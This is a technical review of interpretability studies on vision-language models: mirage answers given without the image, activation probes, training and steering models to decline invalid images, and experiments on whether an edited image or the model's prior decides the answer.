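### How an image becomes tokens

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A learned projection converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, every image becomes 256 vectors in the token sequence, which pass through the same 62 layers as the text. Some models, such as Llama 3.2 11B Vision, feed the image in through separate attention layers instead of placing it in the token sequence.

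The image usually comes before the question, so the activations at the image positions are the same whatever the user asks, because each position can draw only on earlier ones. A mismatch between image and question can therefore show up only at later positions. Removing the image also removes its 256 positions, while replacing it with a black image fills them with vectors that carry no useful detail.

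### Labelling responses by running each question twice

*Mirage Probes* looks for traces of mirages in runs where the model did receive the image. The researchers ran each question with and without its image and labelled the with-image response by comparing the two runs:

- *Mirage-like*: Both responses give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
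- *Non-mirage-like*: Without the image, the model says that it can't answer or is unsure because the image is missing.
- *Ambiguous*: Without the image, the model answers as if it had one, but its answer or wording differs from the with-image response. The researchers discarded these cases.

The non-mirage label depends only on the run without the image. A model that declines to answer when no image is attached may still ignore an attached image, so a probe trained on these labels learns to predict something related to image use but not identical to it.

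Questions that lead to mirages may also differ in topic or wording from those that don't. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. If the five versions produced both mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses, the researchers kept one of each as a matched pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. This gave 82 pairs for Ovis2.5 2B and 369 for Qwen3-VL 32B. The questions came from two medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA, and from the college-level MMMU-Pro.

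The researchers then fed each finished conversation back through the model and recorded its activations, usually averaged over the words of the response. They trained four kinds of probe: a linear probe on one layer, a small neural network on one layer, a linear probe on all layers joined together, and a linear probe on the difference

Δ**h** = **h**(image and question) − **h**(question alone)

The table gives the percent accuracy of residual stream probes trained on matched pairs. The last row gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words of the response. Guessing would score 50%.

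| Probe | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, all three | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Small network | 72.2 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 60.4 |
| Linear, all layers | 67.0 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Linear, difference | 97.4 | 91.8 | 96.0 | 77.4 |
| Words only | 61.9 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 52.2 |

The difference probe did even better, at 98.3%, for Ovis on VQA-RAD when trained on unmatched responses. But it can't classify a response on its own, because it also needs the run of the same question without the image. Those two runs also define the label. If the response is mirage-like, the two texts are nearly the same by definition, so their activations should be similar. If it is non-mirage-like, one of the texts includes a statement that the image is missing, so the activations should differ. Anyone with both texts could apply the labelling rule and get every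 label right without looking at activations.

The ordinary linear probe is more informative because it uses only the with-image run. Its accuracy on the residual stream was 57–75% across models, benchmarks and training sets. The small network did no better on matched pairs, so there is no sign of a more complex code that a linear probe misses. The probe's lead over the word classifier was modest, and with unmatched training data the word classifier did better (72.8% compared with 59.0% for Qwen on all three benchmarks). Probes on attention heads reached 81%, but that is the best test result among all heads in all layers, so luck probably inflates it. Some samples were also tiny, such as the nine matched pairs for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

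The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder or the projection. This is expected, since both process the image without the question.

### Text bias or an invented image?

*Mirage Probes* proposes two kinds of mirage. With a *textual bias*, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores visual information. With a *spurious image*, it forms false visual content internally and answers from that. If this is right, removing clues from the questions would help only with textual bias.

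The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages need the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both kinds of mirage, which makes them harder for a single linear probe. However, training probes only on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that need the image didn't help, although it should have if this inference is right. Those probes were 58.0% accurate on such questions, while probes trained and tested on the remaining questions were 60.0% accurate.

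The researchers respond that a model may not need the image for the same questions as a person. They therefore measure how much the question's text helps the model:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) for Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which means the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question made the correct answer about a third less probable. Mirages on VQA-RAD were more common when PHI was low.

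But PHI only measures help towards the *correct* answer. If a model says "no" to every question about fractures because "no" is the usual answer in such texts, PHI will be low whenever there is a fracture, even though the model hasn't invented an image. VQA-RAD also uses open or yes/no questions, whereas the other two benchmarks use multiple choice. The paper presents the split as a hypothesis and leaves the causal test to later work.

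### Planted content that a model reports as seen

A spurious image could explain a mirage only if models sometimes report internally generated content as visible. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) test this in *Did I See It or Think It?* by inserting a concept, such as a dog, into a model's activations. They compute one direction for the concept from text ("Tell me about dogs") and another from the image positions when the model receives a picture of a dog. They then steer with one of these directions, scaled to the size of the activation it changes.

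The model receives a plain grey image and a prompt explaining that an experimenter may inject "thoughts". It must name what it sees, say whether a thought was injected and name the thought. The table shows Gemma 3 27B's results in percent. The rows also differ in strength, so position alone may not explain the differences.

| Where the direction enters | Direction | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
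|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | From images | 43.3 | 0 |
| Image positions, layer 5 | From images | 62.0 | 0 |
| Image positions, layer 21 | From images | 46.7 | 0 |
| Image positions, layer 21 | Random | 0 | 46.0 |
| Answer positions, layer 37 | From text | 22.7 | 44.7 |

The model could report that something was wrong at the image positions, and it often did when the planted direction was random. But when the direction corresponded to an object, the model described the object as part of the grey image and didn't report an injection.

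The effect also appeared in ordinary captions, when the prompt didn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took 108 real photographs and chose an object that was absent from each. When they added the object's visual direction at the image positions, 87% of the captions mentioned it. No caption mentioned it when they added nothing, a random direction or the direction for another concept. Adding the object's direction had little effect on answers to yes/no questions about it. "Yes" answers rose from 7% to 12–19%, but unrelated and random directions had similar effects.

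These results suggest that a spurious image is possible, but they don't show that ordinary mirages involve one. They also make the proposed split less clear, because doubling the strength of the text-derived direction at the answer positions raised the share of runs in which the model reported the concept as seen from 23% to 51%. A strong verbal association can therefore end up in a description of an image, so a detailed description doesn't imply that the model formed anything visual. Removing a sentence from the prompt that said injected thoughts are separate from the image also raised that share, from 23% to 65%.

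The captioning and layer experiments used one model, and every run included an image, even if it was only grey. A closer test could run the model without an image and look for active visual directions, which are only partly aligned with the text directions for the same concepts. In layer 13, the text direction nearest to a visual one belonged to the same concept only 4% of the time. If a mirage about pneumonia involves a spurious image, the visual direction for pneumonia should be active in the run without an image, and removing it should change the answer. Neither paper reports such a test.

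### When the image begins to matter

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, also compare runs with and without the image, but they track the difference layer by layer. A "chain of embedding" is the sequence of activations at the last token, one per layer. At each layer *l*, they compute the distance between the two runs:

D*ₗ* = 1 − cos(**z***ₗ* with the image, **z***ₗ* without it)

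Long and colleagues then divide the questions by whether removing the image changes the model's answer. The average distance is about the same for both groups in the early layers, but from a certain layer on it is clearly larger for questions where the answer changes. They call this layer the *visual integration point* and find one in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it is around layers 18–20 on all six datasets. In three sizes of Gemma 3, it is about 60% of the way through the network.

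Averaging D*ₗ* from this layer to the last gives each question a score called total visual integration. On a benchmark that requires using the image, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correctness in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The correlation was 0.15 for the same average over earlier layers and 0.09 for the amount of attention to the image. An existing method that increases attention to the image raised the average score from 0.038 to 0.144, though accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%.

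The integration point follows partly from how the researchers formed the groups, because late activations at the last token must differ when the answers do, as in Yeh and Li's study. The method also shows where the separation starts, which may be later than the point where the image information leaves the image positions. In Gemma 3 27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced a photograph's activations with those of a grey image from a chosen layer onward. Starting the replacement by layer 15 removed the photograph's interference with reports of injected thoughts, but starting at layer 25 or later did not, because the relevant information had already reached the text. Layer 25 is about 40% of the way through the network, so the model may gather visual information well before it separates the two groups of answers.

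A high score doesn't mean the answer is grounded either. If the model declines to answer without an image and misreads the image when it has one, the two runs will differ just as much.

### Evidence that the model encodes but doesn't use

An image can be present and still have little influence on the answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to trace objects and attributes such as colour through the layers of two models, LLaVA and Qwen. They estimate that the model had encoded the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Allowing for imperfect probes, the lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. These errors look like failures to use visual information rather than failures to take it in. As with the shape-counting network, though, a probe may recover information encoded in a form that the later layers can't use.

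Models can also encode that something is *not* in the image. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA 1.5 yes/no questions, some containing a word that didn't match the picture, such as "bed" when the picture showed a dog lying in a meadow. Certain MLP neurons, mostly in the middle layers, responded differently to words depending on whether they matched the image. Setting 900 of these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from 48.0% to 41.5%, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5%. Changing random neurons had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the signal, but only weakly. Some of the effect may come from the neurons making the model more likely to answer "no" to any question, since zeroing them also slightly raised accuracy on questions whose correct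 answer was "yes".

A probe meant to detect absence can easily detect something else. Luo and colleagues trained a probe in Qwen3-VL 8B to distinguish the photographs with one part edited out from the originals. It reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answer. But a probe on image positions far from the missing part did as well as one on the part itself (0.734 and 0.727). The signal may therefore be a trace of the editing software rather than a representation of the missing part.

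### Why training can leave a model that ignores the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer *A*, given the question *Q* and the image *V*. The average loss is

L = E[−log p(*A* | *Q*, *V*)]

The argument compares two models:

1. A model that uses the image as well as possible reaches a loss of H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known.
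2. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone.
3. The gap between them is H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the information that the image adds to the question.
4. If the questions largely give away their answers, this gap is small, and a model that ignores the image has a nearly minimal loss.

Suppose the answer to a question about fractures is "no" for 95% of training images, and the image always shows the correct answer. A model that uses the image can reach a loss of 0. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20. If the answers were evenly split, the lowest possible loss without using the image would be about 0.69.

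A model that uses the image still has a small advantage, so the argument shows only that training may reward grounding weakly. The researchers add that the language model has already been trained on text, so answering from the question is easier to learn. How far the premise holds depends on the subject. Across ten domains, having the image improved accuracy by about 1 to 77 percentage points.

The argument has a second part, about the missing and mismatched images that training data lack. The researchers suppose that a model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

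p(*a* | *q*, no image) = Σ*ᵥ* p(*a* | *q*, *v*) p(*v* | *q*)

If one image is far more likely than the rest, the model answers as though it had received that image. This is an assumption about models rather than a result. If the model's estimate of the likely images matches the training data, the sum equals p(*a* | *q*), the best prediction from the text alone. An answer from a spurious image and an answer from textual bias would then have the same probability, so researchers could make the proposed split only by examining the activations.

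### Adding the missing cases to training

The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two stages, one for each part of the argument. In theory, the first stage makes ignoring the image costly. It measures how much an image *v* raises the probability of the answer:

advantage(*v*) = log p(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log p(*a* | *q*, no image)

The model then has to give the correct image a higher advantage than several wrong ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of

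exp(advantage of the correct image) / Σ exp(advantage of each image)

A model that ignores the image gives every candidate the same advantage, so its loss with five candidates is ln 5, or about 1.61. Ignoring the image is no longer optimal if the image carries any information about the answer, because using that information can lower the loss.

The practical results don't depend on this proof. When the researchers trained with this contrast, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The method they adopted compares representations of the question and the images without using answers. By itself, it raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 45.0% to 72.6%.

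The second stage, *support completion*, produces most of the training's effect. Each training question appears with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise. The table shows results from running only this stage on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with different training examples. The middle columns give mirage rates in percent, and the last gives the percentage of correct images on which the model declined.

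| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Declined with correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Correct and black | 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0 |
| Correct and same-domain wrong | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four | 0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
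| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

Training only on correct images made mirages almost universal, which fits the claim that ordinary training never teaches a model to decline. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images reduced mirages only slightly, so general practice at refusing isn't enough to prevent them.

The table is also relevant to whether the model has a single signal for missing visual evidence. Training the model to decline black images had no evident benefit for wrong images, as if it had learned only to recognise black. Training it on both kinds of wrong image did reduce mirages on black ones, from 72.4% to 21.8%, so it learned something more general in that case. But these are changes in behaviour after training, so they don't show what the original model represented.

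The extra refusals on valid images varied widely. Over four training runs of the full method on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model declined to answer for 3.5–25.0% of these images, and it declined most often in the runs with the fewest mirages. In one run with InternVL3 8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined to answer for 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

### Checking the image before the model answers

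A system can also check the image first and withhold the answer if the image doesn't fit the question. Miah and colleagues do this with CLIP, a separate model that learned to match images with text. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, they find the ten patches most similar to the question and average their similarity. Their hypothesis is that this average rises through the layers if the image is relevant. They combine four numbers with fixed weights:

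score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer average + 0.15 × rise from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope

With thresholds on this score and a simple check for blank images, the method correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated or blank. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid by design, and the method wrongly accepted 10% of these, or 7.5% of all inputs. Without a detector, the models answered 76–100% of the questions with invalid images, or 57.3–75.0% of all inputs.

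The method works less well when the wrong image comes from the same domain, where mirages are hardest to spot. Its AUROC was 0.905 for wrong images from other domains but 0.740 for those from the same domain, and it was at chance (0.497) for same-domain images on one radiology benchmark. Tracking similarity through the layers added little, since the final similarity alone did about as well as the combined score.

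CLIP has no access to the answering model, so its success shows only that the mismatch is detectable from the input. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL 7B at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.903, compared with about 0.825 for the CLIP score on the same questions. The probe had the advantage of labelled training data, but a classifier trained on the CLIP measurements reached only 0.864. The answering model's activations therefore seem to contain more information about the mismatch than CLIP does, even though the model usually answers anyway. The choice of layer matters, because the same kind of probe scored 0.813 at layer 7.

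*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also tested the *Mirage Probes* method as a detector. Using this detector left mirages on 13.1% of invalid inputs, compared with 6.4% after support completion. Accuracy on valid images was also lower with the detector, at 39.4% compared with 50.6% after support completion.

### Steering a model to abstain

Unlike detectors, which leave the answering model unchanged, the method in *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steers LLaVA 1.6 7B while it processes the prompt. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. Some questions had a mismatched image, asked about an absent object, contained a false premise or had no correct option. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and others that were more active when it answered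 correctly. To steer the model, they added the directions of the abstention features and subtracted those of the answering features, more strongly when the abstention features were already active.

On one benchmark, this raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. Steering with ordinary activation directions gave similar results (45.2% correct abstention and 33.1% accuracy), so the sparse features weren't essential. Another benchmark has an answerable and an unanswerable version of each question, and the model must handle both correctly. The table shows the percentage of pairs the model got right, along with the best result from methods that reject uncertain answers.

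| Why the question is unanswerable | No steering | Dr. No | Best uncertainty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image doesn't fit the question | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| The correct option has been removed | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |

Steering beat the uncertainty methods only when the image didn't fit the question, the only one of these cases where visual evidence is missing. When the correct option is absent, the image still contains the answer, and the model has to detect that no option matches it. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that abstention has no universal signal.

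The signals may only appear to differ because of how the features were chosen. Of the unanswerable questions, the search included only those for which the model had already selected "Unanswerable", so the features reflect the kinds of problem the model could already handle, as well as the choice of that option. If the model rarely abstained when the correct option was absent, the search would have included few such examples. Searching separately for each kind of problem, with equal numbers of examples, would show whether the signals really differ.

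## Interventions on vision-language models when the image contradicts the prior

If a photograph shows an ostrich with three legs and a vision-language model answers that it has two, the evidence was in the input, but the model either misread it or relied on its prior instead. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by editing images to contradict the prior, then changing parts of the model as it runs. Two such studies from 2026 include the same model but seem to disagree, since the prior nearly always overrides the image in one, while the image usually prevails in the other.

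### Counting legs on altered animals

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images from VLMBias, which matches familiar pictures with edited versions. One pair shows an ordinary ostrich and the same ostrich edited to have three legs. In other pairs, the edit changes the number of chess pieces on a board or the elements of a logo. Both images in a pair come with the same question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

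Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. It gave the same answer for the edited image in 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the ordinary image right. Rewording the question as "Count the legs of this animal" hardly helped, and the model still gave the same answer for both images in 120 of 132 pairs.

To test whether the model represented the extra leg, the researchers trained a small neural network, or probe, at each of its 36 layers to read a count from one to nine from the last token of the prompt. They trained the probes on unrelated photographs and considered only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. In 49.8% of the failures where the model gave the familiar count, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter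 version.

In about half of these failures or more, the right count could be decoded from the model, but it still gave the familiar one. In the rest, it may never have counted the extra leg, which would make them cases of misread evidence. The boundary between the two groups is rough because a failure could qualify as decodable at any of several layers, and the readings for a single image often change from layer to layer. It would help to know how often the same probes find three legs on the ordinary ostrich.

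In later layers, the probes tended to switch to the familiar count. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the prior suppresses the true count, because the probes were trained only on images that the model had counted correctly. For those images, the true count and the model's answer are the same, so a late probe may be decoding the answer the model is about to give rather than the true count.

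### When the edit reaches the output

Zhou and colleagues also measured at which layer the edit starts to influence the answer. They patched the last prompt token's activation from the run with the edited image into the run with the ordinary image, one layer at a time. For each patch, they measured the shift in the difference between two scores, the model's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar count. The table gives the average shift for the 3-billion-parameter model, and its last column divides each shift by the shift at the end of the network.

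| Activation replaced | Shift towards the edited count | Share of the final shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
| After the attention step in layer 27 | 0.227 | 75% |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| Output of the last layer | 0.301 | 100% |

More than half of the total shift appeared during a single attention step, and the MLP in the same layer added nothing. A separate correlational analysis was consistent with this: the edit's effect on the probe was weakly correlated with its effect on the output in layers 12–23, but strongly correlated in layers 24–35. The 7-billion-parameter model and LLaVA 7B showed a similar late correlation, beginning 59% and 77% of the way through the network, respectively.

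Part of this pattern is unavoidable because the model computes its answer from the last layer's activation at this position, so replacing that activation replaces the output. The 0.301 in the bottom row is therefore the average difference between the model's outputs for the two images, and swaps in the layers just before the last one have nearly the same effect. The difference is also small, since it multiplies the probability of the edited count relative to the familiar one by only about 1.35. The inserted activations come from runs that nearly always ended in the wrong answer, so the swaps show where a weak influence arrives but not how to correct the error.

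Earlier swaps can have a small effect even if the model uses the image at those layers. A swap at layer 10 changes only the last token. The image positions still hold the ordinary two-legged ostrich, and later attention heads can read the count from them. Replacing the last token therefore has little effect until that token has collected the evidence from the image positions.

Direct evidence for this comes from Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They gave nine models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and inserted activations from a run with an ordinary yellow one. They did this at one layer per model and counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the image to the usual colour:

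| Positions replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All text positions | 0–2% |
| All image positions | 51–84% |
| Every position | 60–84% |

The result in the bottom row is expected, because replacing every position at one layer makes the rest of the computation the same as for the yellow banana. The other rows show that, at these layers, the colour was still stored at the image positions and had not moved to the text. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last token doesn't work in vision-language models, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it works once the information has reached that token. Layer 27 therefore seems to be where much of the evidence reaches the last token. Patching the image positions layer by layer would show up to which layer the answer depends on them.

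Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues points to the later layers without relying on the last token. They fine-tuned the model on VLMBias pairs, which raised its accuracy on a set of edited images from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then copied groups of fine-tuned layers into the original model. Accuracy rose most when the transplant grew to cover the last 14–20 layers. Transplanting only the middle layers raised it to 24.3%. But the training images came from the same collection as the test images, so the fine-tuned layers may have partly memorised the edits.

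### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models depend on visual detail in images that have not been edited this way. They blurred the images of twelve standard benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were no longer distinguishable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if the model gave it at every step, which excludes answers that change and later return by chance.

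On average, 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 28.7% from Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 48.1% from LLaVA 7B stayed the same at every level of blur. Overall accuracy fell by 12–28 percentage points under the strongest blur, but the unchanged answers were slightly more accurate than the models' answers to the full set of clear images. Many answers that benchmarks count as correct therefore don't change when the image loses detail.

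Answers that don't change when the image is blurred need not come from the prior. On RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, blurring reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers stayed the same, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that uses the image every time could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose it is 93% accurate on clear images, with its errors split evenly between "yes" and "no", and it says "no" whenever it can't make out the object. If half of the questions have the answer "no", its accuracy under the strongest blur is 50%, half of its answers never change, and 93% of those are correct.

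Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence survives. The same problem affects *Mirage Probes*, which used unchanged answers as labels. A model's explanations can sometimes help show whether its unchanged answer is justified. In one example, a model kept answering that some cows were eating hay, though the benchmark's answer was grains. As the blur increased, it justified its answer less by what it could see and more by what cows usually eat.

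### Recoloured objects and what is usual

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 467 images of objects in the wrong colour, from the dataset that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used. For a blue strawberry, they asked the model either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The image doesn't show what colour strawberries usually are, so the right answer to the second question is "red". "Prior override" in the title therefore refers to a model correctly using its memory despite a misleading image, although the term has referred to an error so far in this report.

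The five models had 3 to 10 billion parameters. They answered at least 86% of the "here" questions correctly. On the "usually" questions, their accuracy was 92–96% when the strawberry in the image was red but fell to 17.7–55.7% when it was blue, because they tended to report the colour shown.

To find the components responsible, Lietzow and colleagues kept the image fixed and copied activations at the last token between the "here" run and the "usually" run, in both directions. They measured each run by Δ, the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the colour shown. The restoration score is the share of the difference between the two runs that a patch reproduces:

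R = (Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ in the source run − Δ before patching)

Suppose Δ is +2 in the "usually" run, so the model answers "red", and −4 in the "here" run, so it answers "blue". Copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers Δ from +2 to −1:

R = (−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = 0.5

The patch reproduces half of the difference, and the answer changes to "blue". Suppose that copying the same head's output in the other direction raises Δ from −4 to −1. The score is again 0.5, since (−1 + 4) / (2 + 4) = 0.5, but the answer is still "blue". A head can thus have the same influence in both directions but change the answer in only one, if one answer started with a narrower lead.

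Most heads had scores near zero. Lietzow and colleagues classed 2.5–4.8% of heads as outliers, mainly in the second half of the network. Some of these moved the answer towards the source run in both directions, and the others opposed it. The main ablation removed only the first group, 8 to 24 heads per model, and changed 68–96% of the correct "usually" answers but only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers. The researchers conclude that models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from memory.

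A few of the late heads write the colour into the residual stream, much like the memory and context heads in text models. Most of the others seem to control where information comes from. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, these heads attend less to the image when the question includes the word "usually". In Google's PaliGemma models, they attend to the image about equally with or without that word, but pass on different information.

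### How one-sided is the mechanism?

The example above suggests one reason for caution about the ablation. On the recoloured images, models often failed to give the usual colour, so their correct "usually" answers may have scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. An ablation that reduced this margin equally for both kinds of answer would then change far more "usually" answers than "here" answers. Comparing "usually" and "here" answers that had similar margins before the ablation would test this.

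The heads may also carry the instruction rather than the memory. The two runs differ only in the question, so the method finds heads that respond to the difference between "usually" and "here". If removing a head stops the model from using the word "usually", the model may describe the picture instead. Minder and colleagues used a similar contrast between instructions to find their direction for choosing between passage and memory.

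Lietzow and colleagues acknowledged this problem and repeated the analysis, keeping the question fixed and changing the image between the ordinary and recoloured versions. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers removed the heads found by each analysis.

| Model | Question varied: "usually" answers | Question varied: "here" answers | Image varied: "usually" answers | Image varied: "here" answers |
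|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

The researchers stress that even 40.6% is well below the 68–96% in the main experiment. But in three of the five models, the heads found by varying the image mattered more for "here" answers than for "usually" answers, so answers from the image can also depend on particular heads. The evidence still favours some asymmetry, though a smaller one than the main experiment suggests.

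The main result extended beyond colour. On odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, removing the heads found there changed 38–59% of answers about what is usual but 4–14% of answers about the picture. These tests used only 17 to 33 images per model, and in LLaVA-NeXT the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the prior wins in one study and the image in the other

Differences between models can't explain the contradiction, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The model gave the edited count for 6 of 197 images, but it reported an object's altered colour in most cases when asked what colour the object was, and often even when asked what colour such objects usually are.

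| | *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* | *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | One part more or fewer | A different colour |
| Task | Count | Name a colour |
| Question | About this animal | About this object "here", or about such objects "usually" |
| What differs between the runs | The image | The question, in the main experiment |
| Examples analysed | All 197 pairs | 73–212 of 467, depending on the model |

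The task is probably the most important difference. A strawberry's colour covers most of the object, while a third leg is a small detail that the model has to notice and count. Even when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about recoloured objects without mentioning what was usual, the colour in the image had a higher final score than the usual colour in 58–96% of cases, depending on the model.

Wording matters less for the leg-counting failures than one might expect. "Two" would be a reasonable answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" if the question were about the species. But the model also gave the familiar count when asked to "Count the legs of this animal", which is much harder to read that way. In the colour study, however, the correct answer depends on the wording. If a model answers "blue" to the "usually" question, the image has overridden its knowledge, the reverse of the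 ostrich error.

The studies also differ in their choice of examples. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only images for which a model gave the shown colour to the "here" question and the usual colour to the "usually" question. This excludes all prior overrides, the cases in which a model answers a question about the image from its prior instead, so the heads they found may play no part in overrides. VLMBias, by contrast, was built to catch models following familiar expectations.

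The two kinds of conflict may involve the same part of the network. Six of the nine heads that Lietzow and colleagues removed from Qwen2.5-VL 3B are in layers 26–28, close to the attention step where Zhou and colleagues found the jump. Zhou and colleagues didn't examine individual heads, so the overlap may be a coincidence. A direct test would use the same animals with a new colour in one version and an extra leg in another, and ask both "here" and "usually" questions about each.

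An image can also override the prior when the prompt contains no question about the picture or about what is usual. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, had models complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the" next to a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. They kept only items where the model favoured the usual word ("moon") without the picture. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the usual word in only 27% of cases and Gemma 3 12B in only 24%.

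Ortu and colleagues then picked 20 late heads that favoured the usual word and 20 that favoured the picture's word. Increasing the first group's attention to the text and reducing the second group's attention to the image raised the share of usual words to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma. The opposite change lowered it to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Changing 100 random heads had little effect. As in the colour study, a small group of late heads can control whether the model follows the image or its prior. The heads that favoured the picture also seem to be specific to such conflicts, since reducing their attention to images didn't affect accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects are present.

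### When the picture only identifies the subject

In all of these experiments, the image contains the evidence. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) instead puts the evidence in the text and uses the image only to identify the subject of the question. For example, a model reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then receives either the tower's name or a photograph of it and must say where it is. The study includes only facts that the model could recall from both the name and the picture, so knowledge gaps can't explain the difference between results with names and results with photographs.

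The table shows the percentage of answers from memory, with the figure for names before the slash and the figure for pictures after it.

| Model | Person's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 / 25 | 2 / 83 | 6 / 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 / 13 | 4 / 3 | 13 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26 / 61 | 22 / 35 | 4 / 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 14 / 22 | 35 / 56 | 15 / 24 |
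| Ministral 3 8B | 49 / 77 | 89 / 99 | 26 / 75 |

For these kinds of fact, six of the seven models relied more on memory when given a picture rather than a name. For others, such as birth years, there was often no difference. The prompt told the models to use both the context and their own knowledge, so answering from memory didn't clearly violate the instructions. But the instruction was the same for names and pictures, so it can't explain the difference between them.

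Paraselli and colleagues propose that the difference is one of timing. When a name appears in the text, early attention heads can connect it with the false statement and suppress the MLPs that would otherwise retrieve the remembered fact. A picture takes more layers to become a recognisable subject, and by then the MLPs have already retrieved the fact. Three interventions support this account:

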